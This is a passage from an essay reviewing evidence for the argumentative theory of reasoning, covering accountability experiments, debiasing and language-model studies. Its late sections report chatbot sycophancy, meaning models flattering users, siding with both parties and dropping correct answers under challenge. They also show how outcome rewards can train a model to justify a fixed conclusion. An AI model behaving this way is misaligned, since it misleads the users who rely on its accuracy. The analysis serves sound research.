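Mercier and Sperber predict that other animals will not make the mistakes that reasoning causes in people. The sunk-cost fallacy fits this prediction fairly well. People commit it when they continue with something because they have already spent money or effort on it, as the British and French governments did with Concorde, a plane they knew would never make a profit. In 1999 Arkes and Ayton argued that people who do this are misapplying the rule "do not waste", and pointed out that animals and young children don't seem to make this mistake. Later experiments found that people were less likely to make it when they could justify the waste.

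The attraction effect is much weaker evidence for the argumentative theory. Researchers have also reported it in monkeys, hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, which don't justify their choices to anyone. Apparently a simpler process that doesn't involve reasons can produce the effect, though it could have different causes in different species, and Simonson's results suggest that a need for justification strengthens it in people.

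### A gamble with an unknown result

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, asked 98 people to imagine they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and to decide whether to play it again. Each person answered three versions of the question, at least a week apart. When told they had won the first game, 69% chose to play again, and 59% did when told they had lost. Only 36% did when they weren't told the result.

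This violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. If you would accept the gamble after a win and also after a loss, you should accept it without knowing which happened, because those are the only possibilities. Since wins and losses were equally likely, you would expect about 64% to accept.

Tversky and Shafir argue that people accept for different reasons after a win and after a loss. Winners can afford to lose $100, while losers want to win their money back. People who don't know the result can't use either reason with confidence, so they decline. Mercier and Sperber report that the effect vanished in a version of the problem where the reason for accepting was the same after a win as after a loss.

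Mercier and Sperber treat this as a case of reasoning causing a mistake. Tversky and Shafir's account also allows nearly the opposite interpretation, because they suggest that people are reluctant to think through each outcome. They found that people followed the principle once they were made aware of what they would do after a win and after a loss. If a little more thought removes the mistake, the cause may be too little reasoning rather than reasoning's social purpose.

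The gamble finding has not replicated well. In 2001 Kühberger and colleagues failed to find the effect with the original stakes, with smaller ones or with real money. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated two of Tversky and Shafir's problems with 890 people. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which is 0 when knowing the result makes no difference to people's choices and rises as the difference grows.

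| Problem | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated gamble | 0.26 | 0.11 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Paying to know | 0.22 | 0.30 |

In the "paying to know" problem, people deciding whether to buy a holiday could pay to wait until they learned an exam result. Their tendency to pay for the wait was at least as strong as in the original study, so the failure to replicate the gamble result doesn't refute the general idea that people want to know which reason they are acting on.

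Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, recruited 1,119 people and found that the order of the questions mattered. When people answered the questions with known results first, the overall share accepting with an unknown result was roughly consistent with the sure-thing principle. When the questions with unknown results came first, people accepted those gambles more often than the others, the reverse of the original finding. The original effect appeared only among more cautious people who had answered the questions with known results first. This is hard to reconcile with Tversky and Shafir's explanation, because having just considered what they would do after a win and after a loss should have helped these people obey the principle.

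Broekaert and colleagues also warn against reading too much into any one person's answers. In the original experiment, 40 people accepted a second gamble both after a win and after a loss, and 26 of them refused it when the first result was unknown. Someone who accepts such gambles 70% of the time, whatever they know, would still refuse the unknown one 30% of the time. Chance can't easily explain 26 refusals out of 40, but in Broekaert's experiment, with the same stakes, fewer than one in five of those who accepted after both known results refused when the result was unknown.

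### A chocolate cockroach

The attraction and disjunction effects show that people are inconsistent, but not that they end up with something they like less. In 1999, Christopher Hsee tested more directly whether they do. He offered people a choice between a two-ounce, cockroach-shaped chocolate worth $2 and a half-ounce, heart-shaped one worth 50 cents. Of these people, 68% chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more.

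Mercier and Sperber argue that disgust at a piece of chocolate is hard to justify because it seems irrational, whereas anyone can defend choosing the bigger and more valuable piece. They call the choice of the cockroach-shaped chocolate "certainly the wrong one", which is too strong. Someone might take the $2 chocolate to share or give away, or might think that four times as much chocolate is worth a little disgust. The result shows that people don't always choose what they expect to enjoy most, but they may have had other reasons for their choice besides enjoyment.

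In another of Hsee's experiments, the easily justified choice may have been the better one. People who saw only one music dictionary rated it higher if it had 10,000 entries and was in pristine condition than if it had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both preferred the larger one. Mercier and Sperber suggest that people fall back on reasons because they don't know how many entries a music dictionary should have. But seeing both also gave people useful information, and most people who need a music dictionary would probably rather have twice as many entries than an undamaged cover.

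### The cost of listing reasons

In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, people who had to give reasons for their preferences were later less satisfied with what they chose. In other experiments, giving reasons made people's choices agree less with expert ratings and made their stated attitudes worse predictors of what they would do. Halberstadt and Levine found that giving reasons also made people worse at predicting basketball results.

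These experiments are better evidence of harm than Hsee's, because later satisfaction and basketball scores don't depend on the experimenter's opinion of what people should want. They fit the idea that people mention whatever reasons are easy to put into words and then choose accordingly. But the experimenters asked people for their reasons, so the results don't show how often people do this unprompted, or whether they do it with an audience in mind.

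A bolder claim was that people decide best when they don't consciously think at all. Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues told people the features of several flats or cars, some of which had more good features than others. Some people chose immediately, some thought for a few minutes first, and some spent the same amount of time on a distracting task before choosing. The distracted people chose best, which Dijksterhuis attributed to "unconscious thought".

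Other researchers had trouble repeating this result, and a 2008 meta-analysis by Acker found no overall advantage for unconscious thought. Mercier and Sperber accept this, but they point out that conscious thought had no significant advantage over choosing immediately either, even though comparing pros and cons is what reasoning is for on the classical view. This is a fair point against the classical view, but it only weakly supports their own, because the failure of a few minutes of thought to help doesn't show that people were looking for a justification to give others.

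### Reasons for others or for oneself

Even the results that hold up can be explained by people wanting a reason to settle a choice for themselves, rather than to justify it to others. A shopper who can't decide between price and quality may pick a beer because it is at least cheaper than another one, even if nobody will ever ask about the choice. Simonson's data give this explanation some support. In his statistical analysis, clearly beating another option multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about five among students who might have to justify their choices, and by about three among students whose answers were confidential. He suggested that such a reason helps people break a tie, and also that people may absorb other people's standards and apply them when alone. If they do, the argumentative theory can explain the confidential choices too, but so can almost any theory on which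 people like to have reasons.

Some experiments that seem relevant can't settle this. Keeping people busy with a second task would show whether an effect depends on reasoning, but it would interfere with private reasoning just as much as with preparation for an argument. Researchers have to change whom the reasons are for while leaving the options alone. Mercier and Sperber cite three ways of doing this:

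- **Making the decision public.** People relied more on reasons when they knew others would learn what they had chosen.
- **Asking for advice.** People also relied more on reasons when they were advising someone, since an adviser may have to explain the advice.
- **Having people choose for someone else.** People were less prone to these effects than when they chose for themselves.

The results for public decisions and advice match the theory's predictions. The last result is more puzzling, since people who choose for someone else would seem to have a greater need to justify their choice. Mercier and Sperber say that they have less need for a practical, justifiable decision, but they could as easily have explained the opposite result. In a sharper test, researchers would tell some people that others will see their choice but never hear their reasons, and tell another group that they will have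 to explain their choice. The two groups should choose alike if people only want to look sensible, but the second group should be more drawn to options with good arguments for them if people are preparing to argue.

Mercier and Sperber concede that in most cases reasoning probably leads people to good decisions, and not only because good decisions are easier to justify. Many of the reasons people use come from their culture, and people have had time to discard some of the bad ones. For example, people who learned the sunk-cost rule in class can use it to justify abandoning a failing project. Without the rule, they might have continued because stopping would look wasteful.

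## Experiments on people who must answer to an audience

If private reasoning prepares people for challenges, it should change when they expect one. Experimenters can test this by telling some participants that they will have to justify themselves to somebody, an expectation psychologists call accountability.

The effects of accountability depend on what participants know about the audience and on what the audience will judge. The audience may judge how people reached a decision (process accountability) or how well it turned out (outcome accountability).

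The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn about it. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They usually gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not. So accountability seems to affect how people take in evidence, as well as how carefully they word their answers.

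### Liberal, conservative and unknown audiences

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these people knew nothing about the other participant's views, while the rest heard that the participant was consistently liberal or conservative.

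Participants wrote down their thoughts about each issue and rated each policy on scales such as "foolish" to "wise". Some wrote their thoughts first, while others rated the policies first and so had already taken a position when they started writing.

The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. They gave a 1 to someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone disagreed. They gave a 3 to someone torn between horror at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person. They gave a 5 to someone who explained why victims and criminals would see the issue differently, and who supported the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain.

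| Expected audience | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, ratings given first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, ratings given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

(Opinions also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.)

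People who knew their audience's views shifted towards them, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift automatically, to save effort, in which case the order of the tasks shouldn't have mattered. Because it did, they concluded that the people who shifted had tried to imagine the audience's perspective and had partly adopted it.

The 1989 participants gave their ratings while they still expected the conversation, so the ratings don't show whether their minds had changed for good. The changes may have been temporary. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back once the audience has gone.

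When people didn't know the audience's views and wrote first, their thoughts became more complex. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, because people seem to look for the objections that either side might raise. Their average opinion hardly moved, even though choosing the middle of the scale would have been safe. But the improvement in complexity was modest, as their average score of 2.05 was well short of the 3 given to someone who sees two sides of an issue.

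Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already given their ratings, making their thoughts simpler. This is defensive bolstering, in which people look for reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong. The drop in complexity was clear for the unknown and liberal audiences, but for the conservative audience it would not be significant on an ordinary two-sided test.

### What the audience changes

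This experiment tests the argumentative theory more closely than the earlier ones on solitary thought, because the issues stay the same and only the audience changes. If accountability just made people try harder to be right, it should have made their thoughts more balanced even after they had taken a position. The result also fits poorly with Frankish's suggestion that people collect arguments to strengthen their own resolve. People with no audience have just as much use for resolve, yet their thoughts were no simpler after they had given their ratings.

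But that is also awkward for Mercier and Sperber. They think people who reason alone about an opinion tend to prepare to defend it, even when nobody has challenged them. The anonymous group had opinions and time to think, yet its members didn't simplify their thoughts.

Another measure from the experiment fits the theory better. Most participants were liberal. In the anonymous group, those who gave their ratings first then listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 for those who wrote their thoughts first. So taking a position may lead people to find more reasons for their own side even without an audience, while expecting an audience also makes them less willing to consider the other side. Part of the first effect could be unrelated to argument, because people who have just rated a policy as wise have their reasons fresh in mind.

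The unknown audience raises a different problem, because Mercier predicts that people won't make much effort to anticipate objections when it is easier to wait and see which ones come up. These participants apparently did. Perhaps being unable to answer a stranger's objection in a recorded conversation is more embarrassing than having to think of a better argument while looking for a flat with your partner. That explanation relies on the need to look competent, which Mercier and Sperber added to their theory later.

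Conformity also fits that later version better than the original. If you adopt your listener's opinion, you no longer need to persuade them, but you may still want them to think well of you. People could have learned all these responses from years of explaining themselves to parents, teachers and employers, so we can't tell from the experiment what reasoning evolved for.

### When accountability improves judgment

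Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that only certain kinds of accountability reliably make people more self-critical. People have to learn about it before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience:

- wants an accurate judgment;
- cares more about how people reach a conclusion than about which one they reach;
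- is reasonably well informed; and
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

More effort doesn't always produce better judgments. People who must answer to an audience can pay too much attention to irrelevant details, perhaps because they don't know which ones they will have to discuss. Having to justify a choice also strengthened the attraction effect in Simonson's beer experiment.

Later reviews have also found both desirable and undesirable effects. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from 1970 to 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions. Hall (2015) lists some undesirable ones, including more age stereotyping and worse performance evaluations.

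Most of this research took place in laboratories, usually with students. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted Tetlock's 1983 experiment for professional regulators, who judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to explain themselves took longer, remembered the facts more accurately and weren't swayed by what they had read last.

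Professionals usually know who they answer to, and often what those people want to hear. *Do the Right Thing* reports a study in which staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. This looks like the conformity that Tetlock and colleagues found when people knew their audience's views.

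### Judging the process or the outcome

In laboratory studies, process accountability usually works better than outcome accountability. For example, it makes people less likely to keep investing in a failing project and improves their probability estimates.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the laboratory advantage of process accountability carries over to real organisations. Experimenters usually don't tell people in the process condition what counts as good reasoning, so those people think broadly to prepare for any objection. People in the outcome condition often know the standard they must meet. In a company with an official procedure, an employee knows what will satisfy her manager and may follow the procedure even when it is a bad one. If Patil and colleagues are right, the laboratory advantage comes partly from not knowing what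 the audience wants.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, made the comparison over ten months instead of a single session. They gave 1,850 people the same training and asked them to forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They scored one group on accuracy alone. They scored a second group on process, based on whether its members followed habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and on how other forecasters rated their written explanations. They scored a third group on a combination of accuracy and process.

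The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead grew over the season. Among individuals, the overall difference was small and was not significant on a second measure of accuracy.

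The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers revised their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. Revisions improved the forecast 85% of the time, by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. So people who had to satisfy an audience with their explanations became more persuasive, but their own forecasts were, if anything, slightly worse. This is what you would expect if preparing to justify a judgment and getting it right are partly separate skills.

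Chang and colleagues also report a much worse score, 0.41, for people with no accountability at all. But these people received no feedback on their forecasts, which could explain much of the difference. They had no training either, but that probably mattered less because training made no clear difference in a separate comparison.

A meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), pooled nine experiments, including this one, and found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability. People performed better on complex tasks under outcome accountability and on simple tasks under process accountability. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* had already found that process accountability helped only with simpler judgments. The meta-analysis supports this pattern less than it seems to,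 because its complexity ratings are questionable. For example, it gave inventing ideas for new products the lowest possible complexity rating. Results also varied widely among tasks within each category.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot has an audience too, and its users often tell it their views. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards a user's stated view, or tell users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy.

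Training on human approval can reward a chatbot for agreeing with the user. Typically, people compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a collection of such comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

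OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that was limiting sycophancy.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEPHANT*, gave 11 models two versions of the same moral disputes, each told by a user on a different side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. Some of this may be excusable, since each person's account could make their own behaviour sound more reasonable, but a listener with a consistent view of the dispute shouldn't side with both so often.

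*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged the answers that three now-outdated models gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of cases. The researchers count all of these changes as sycophancy, but in 44% of all cases the model moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in only 15% it abandoned a right answer. The 15% figure is better evidence of a fault, because a model that accepts a correction may have recognised that it was wrong.

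The timing of the challenge made little difference. The models gave way in 62% of cases when the challenge came before they had answered, and in 57% when it came afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues assume that people find conforming less attractive once they have committed to an opinion, because they don't want to seem to lack conviction. These models showed little sign of this effect.

The comparison with human conformity has other limits. Tetlock's participants who expected a conversation reported feeling more nervous and embarrassed. A model's agreement can come from rewards it received in training, without any expectation about what the user will do next. It is also hard to test whether a model really changed its mind. Researchers can check later whether a person has returned to their earlier opinion, but a chatbot that doesn't carry information between conversations will always return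 to its earlier answer, whether it gave way to pressure or to a good argument.

These studies also measure the models' answers, not their reasoning. A model might work out the right answer and then defer to the user, or it might build a one-sided case for the user's view, which would be much more like defensive bolstering. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the chain of thought and test whether it affected the answer.

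## Trials of considering the opposite and of devil's advocates

Mercier and Sperber think that people can find objections but rarely look for objections to their own opinions. If so, asking people for such objections should improve their judgement. Asking for more reasons in favour should do nothing, because people already supply those without being asked. Psychologists have tried both kinds of request, mostly to try to reduce overconfidence.

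### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people general knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and said how likely it was to be right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions this way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

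Without the reasons, people were right 63% of the time but gave an average probability of 72%, so they were overconfident by 9 points. With the reasons, they were right 67% of the time and gave an average of 70%, which cut their overconfidence to 3 points.

A second experiment tested which reasons had helped. People chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. The table compares these answers with earlier ones for which the same people wrote no reasons.

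| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence, without → with reasons | Calibration error, without → with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting their answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against their answer | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people give and how often they are right. For example, if they are right 70% of the time when they say 90%, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04.

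Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, which suggests that people had already thought of one. This result also shows that the benefit in the first experiment didn't come just from working harder, since writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

The evidence that opposing reasons help is weaker than it looks. The only significant change in the table was the fall in calibration error among people who wrote an opposing reason, and it was no larger than the fall among people who wrote one supporting and one opposing reason. The first experiment, where people had to search for every reason on both sides, is more convincing.

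People also found it hard to argue against themselves. Of the 66 people asked to write an opposing reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones, and the table omits them. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. For example, someone might write that they remember a painting of Romans and Sabines, then add that they may be misremembering it.

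Few people care whether the Sabines were Roman, so it isn't obvious that anyone was preparing to defend an answer. In the first experiment, people also wrote more reasons for answers than against them, whichever answer they went on to choose. This is more like Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy than myside bias. But people's confidence correlated 0.66 with how strong they thought their first reason for the chosen answer was, and not at all with how strong they thought their first reason for the other answer was.

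### Why "be fair" is not enough

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran one experiment on how people judge evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They got others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the experimenters, because "be fair" was a stronger hint about what the experimenters wanted.

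Earlier work on hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once you know it, had found something similar. According to Koriat and colleagues, Fischhoff found in 1977 that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it. The bias shrank greatly when people wrote down how they would have explained the opposite outcome.

This fits Kunda's account, in which people don't notice that their search for reasons was one-sided. Someone who feels objective sees nothing to change when told to be fair. They need something specific to look for, much as Dawson's students did better when they had a reason to look for an exception to the rule. So if these prompts supply a missing motive, it is a motive to find objections rather than a general wish to be right, which is roughly what the argumentative theory predicts.

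But the technique also works where people have no opinion to defend. After someone suggests a number, people's estimates tend to drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that experts' estimates drifted less if they listed arguments against the suggested value. Their explanation is that a number brings to mind facts that fit it, and listing objections brings other facts to mind. This could also explain the Sabines without assuming that reasoning is for argument.

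### How to consider the opposite, and how it backfires

Someone who wants to use these findings could do the following:

1. State the opinion so that it could turn out to be wrong, for example "the builders will finish by June".
2. Imagine that it did turn out to be wrong, and write down one or two reasons why. Leave out the reasons in favour, which will come to mind anyway.
3. Check that each reason could stand alone. "The builders finished their last two jobs late" can, but "I may be a bit optimistic" only qualifies the original opinion.
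4. Only then decide how likely the opinion is to be right.

The same method works for judging evidence, where readers ask whether they would have found a study equally convincing if it had come out the other way.

Trying to think of too many objections can increase hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave 79 students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of victory on average. The others learned who had won and said what probability they would have given that side beforehand. They averaged 58%, but 54% if they first listed two ways the other side could have won, and 68% if they tried to list ten.

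The students who tried to list ten managed almost nine on average. They had far more reasons to doubt the outcome, yet found it more predictable. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as a sign that the other side had few ways to win, although listing ten of almost anything is hard. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people tried to list 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. This strengthened their hindsight bias, except when they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

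Listing two alternatives was safer in the war experiment, but it didn't significantly reduce hindsight bias either. So considering the opposite is not a dependable remedy, even when people list only a few alternatives.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

People who struggle to find objections can ask someone else to find them. A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against whatever the group favours. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement.

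Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read the views of three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some conditions the third argued for high compensation. The experimenters presented this dissenter either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at their request, but kept the arguments identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

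The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. This resembles the defensive bolstering in Tetlock's experiment.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes a later experiment on how many solutions people came up with and how good they were. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who really disagreed with the assigned position, and one who agreed with it. The sincere dissenter was more useful than any of the devil's advocates.

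Sincere dissent seems to work better than a devil's advocate partly because the devil's advocate is playing a role. Sincere dissent is evidence that someone has considered the matter and reached a different conclusion, but so is dissent from a devil's advocate who is known to believe the assigned position. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. This makes sense on the argumentative theory, because there is little point in trying to persuade someone who is only playing a part.

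A devil's advocate may still be better than no challenge at all. In their review of team conflict, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice and no built-in conflict. They report the same for dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan and a counterplan. These findings don't conflict with Nemeth's, because she compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters.

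Sincere disagreement has limits too. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand, but add that the benefit quickly disappears when conflict becomes intense.

### Training people to avoid biases

Prompts to consider the opposite and dissenters help only while they are present. Training is meant to make people look for objections unprompted, but early attempts often failed on kinds of problems people had not practised.

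The largest summary is a 2025 meta-analysis by Tangen, Saeri and colleagues, who found 54 randomised trials of training in educational settings, with 10,941 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), so the average trained person did better than about 60% of untrained people, compared with 50% if training had no effect. The University of Queensland's press release about the study, *Change my mind* (2025), says that training can reverse erroneous thinking, which is too optimistic for an effect of this size.

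Some programmes have done better:

- **A single session.** In the two experiments of *Debiasing Decisions*, people played a computer game or watched a video about several biases, including confirmation bias. The effects were medium to large.
- **A semester of classes.** *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (2026) reports effects above 0.8 standard deviations, lasting up to 16 months, for every rule taught except the one about the gambler's fallacy. The comparison was with students in other philosophy classes, so other differences between the classes may have contributed.
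- **Professionals.** Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, tested most of one European country's national risk analysts. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than master's students to begin with, and one session reduced it in both groups.

PsyPost's *Rewiring decision-making* describes the field experiment with the most relevant result for the argumentative theory. Participants had to decide whether to go ahead with a race, and the better choice was not to. Trained participants chose better and spontaneously produced fewer arguments for racing. So training can change which arguments people come up with, not only how they answer when a question reminds them of bias. Mercier and Sperber can accept this, since they think people learn a lot about producing arguments from their culture. But the result does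 mean that myside bias is easier to change than a fixed feature of the mind would be.

### Making a language model argue both sides

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) drew on Mercier and Sperber's theory to try similar prompts on language models. They had a model write arguments for and against each possible answer, then rank them and choose the answer with the strongest case. In another version, the model wrote down what would have to be true for each answer to be right.

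The study tested nine models, now outdated, on nine sets of tasks, for a total of 81 comparisons. Its method beat an ordinary chain of thought in 47 of them. But the breakdown of the results shows that the study counted a success if either of the method's two versions won. Each version alone won only about half the time.

The method helped most when the task was to judge arguments. On one such test, the small model Gemma 2B scored 81% after arguing for and against, compared with 50% with an ordinary chain of thought. On a test of common sense, the method lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 71% to 64%. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that more capable models may switch from a right answer to a wrong one after making a good case for it.

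Adding "Wait", as Tsui did, may carry the same risk, because a model whose first answer is right has to identify any objection to it as weak. Newer reasoning models often generate objections without a special prompt, so two-sided prompting probably helps them less.

A different method tries to reduce bias without producing arguments. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, studied leading questions, such as which health risks of the flavouring MSG have been proven. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between questions that leaned in opposite directions. For each new question, they shifted the activity along this difference by several amounts and combined the predictions, giving more weight to the shifts that best suited the question.

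Kim and Torr tested three small models and counted how often each was right under all three phrasings of a question. On questions about common misconceptions, the method raised this rate from 30% to 59% for Mistral 7B, whereas a debate between copies of the model reduced it to 12%. But on a test of general knowledge, the method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 59% to 50%. They call the problem confirmation bias, but they measured whether a model accepts the assumption in a user's question, which is closer to sycophancy than to defending its own answer.

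### Language models as challengers

A model could also supply people with objections, but like Nemeth's devil's advocate, it will argue for whatever position someone assigns it. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) similarly argue in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* that models are poor challengers during a discussion because they have no real beliefs or stakes in the outcome, and that people may defer to them too readily.

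De Jong and colleagues propose using models before the discussion instead. People would first form their own ideas, then have a model help them express and support them, and finally face the model's counterarguments. They did not test this proposal. The order is a concern because people who have already taken a position may respond to counterarguments with defensive bolstering. De Jong and colleagues also suggest that the model mildly flatter people's ideas before criticising them, so that people become more invested in defending them. This might make the group discussion livelier, but it could also make the model's criticism less effective.

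In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) want models to argue with users directly. They prompted three models to play four characters who question assumptions, rebut arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. When a user asked how to persuade their parents to buy them a new smartphone, the characters asked why the user needed one. Musi and colleagues present these conversations as illustrations and did not measure whether they improved anyone's thinking.

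In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs. The model tailored its counterarguments to the reasons each person had given, so people can respond to good objections even from something with no stake in the matter. But the conversations were meant to move people towards a particular conclusion, not to help them find the weaknesses in whatever they believe. A 2025 study by Ma and colleagues is closer to the second aim. It found that structured deliberation with an AI assistant made people's decisions about graduate admissions more accurate.

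## Training experiments: what rewarded outcomes do to a model's reasoning

Training changes what a model writes by default, while a prompt to argue both sides affects only one conversation. Outcome rewards can encourage either honest reasoning or justification, depending on which answers earn them.

### How the reward reaches the chain of thought

Suppose a model reads a question x, writes a chain of thought z, and gives an answer a. It picks each piece of text at random, with probabilities π that depend on θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole attempt is

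π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) × π(a | x, z).

The reward R(a) depends only on the answer. Training tries to raise J, the average reward, by changing θ in the direction

∇J = E[R(a) × (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(a | x, z))].

This is the policy gradient. E stands for the average over many attempts, and ∇log π(z | x) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the chain z. A chain consists of tokens (words or parts of words) z₁, z₂ and so on. Its probability is the product of theirs, so

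∇log π(z | x) = ∇log π(z₁ | x) + ∇log π(z₂ | x, z₁) + …

The same R(a) multiplies every term. If an attempt at Wason's card task ends with "E and 7", a sentence explaining why the 7 matters gets the same credit as a false remark about the K that had no effect on the answer. Developers often subtract the average reward from R(a), so that worse-than-average attempts become less likely, but the result is still one number for the whole attempt.

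Over many attempts, the credit for things that don't affect the outcome cancels out. The false remark about the K appears in both successes and failures, so on average training neither encourages nor removes it. But training consistently encourages any way of writing that leads to the rewarded answer more often than the alternatives.

### Deriving an answer or justifying a guess

Imagine that a model has only two styles. It can derive its answer, or it can guess and then write a justification. It derives with probability p, and earns the reward with probability D when it derives and G when it guesses. Its average reward is

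J = pD + (1 − p)G.

Training acts on the log-odds of deriving, s = log(p / (1 − p)). A small increase in s raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the push on the log-odds is

dJ/ds = p(1 − p)(D − G).

If the model starts out using both styles equally often, p(1 − p) is 0.25. The table shows three cases with made-up success rates:

| What earns the reward | Success when deriving | Success when justifying a guess | Push towards deriving |
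|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to a hard problem | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| The right answer to an easy problem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One fixed conclusion, right or wrong | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.125 |

When only one conclusion earns the reward, honest reasoning reaches it half the time, while a chain of thought that starts from that conclusion always reaches it. Training then pushes the model towards justifying the conclusion as strongly as it pushes the model towards deriving the answer on the hard problem.

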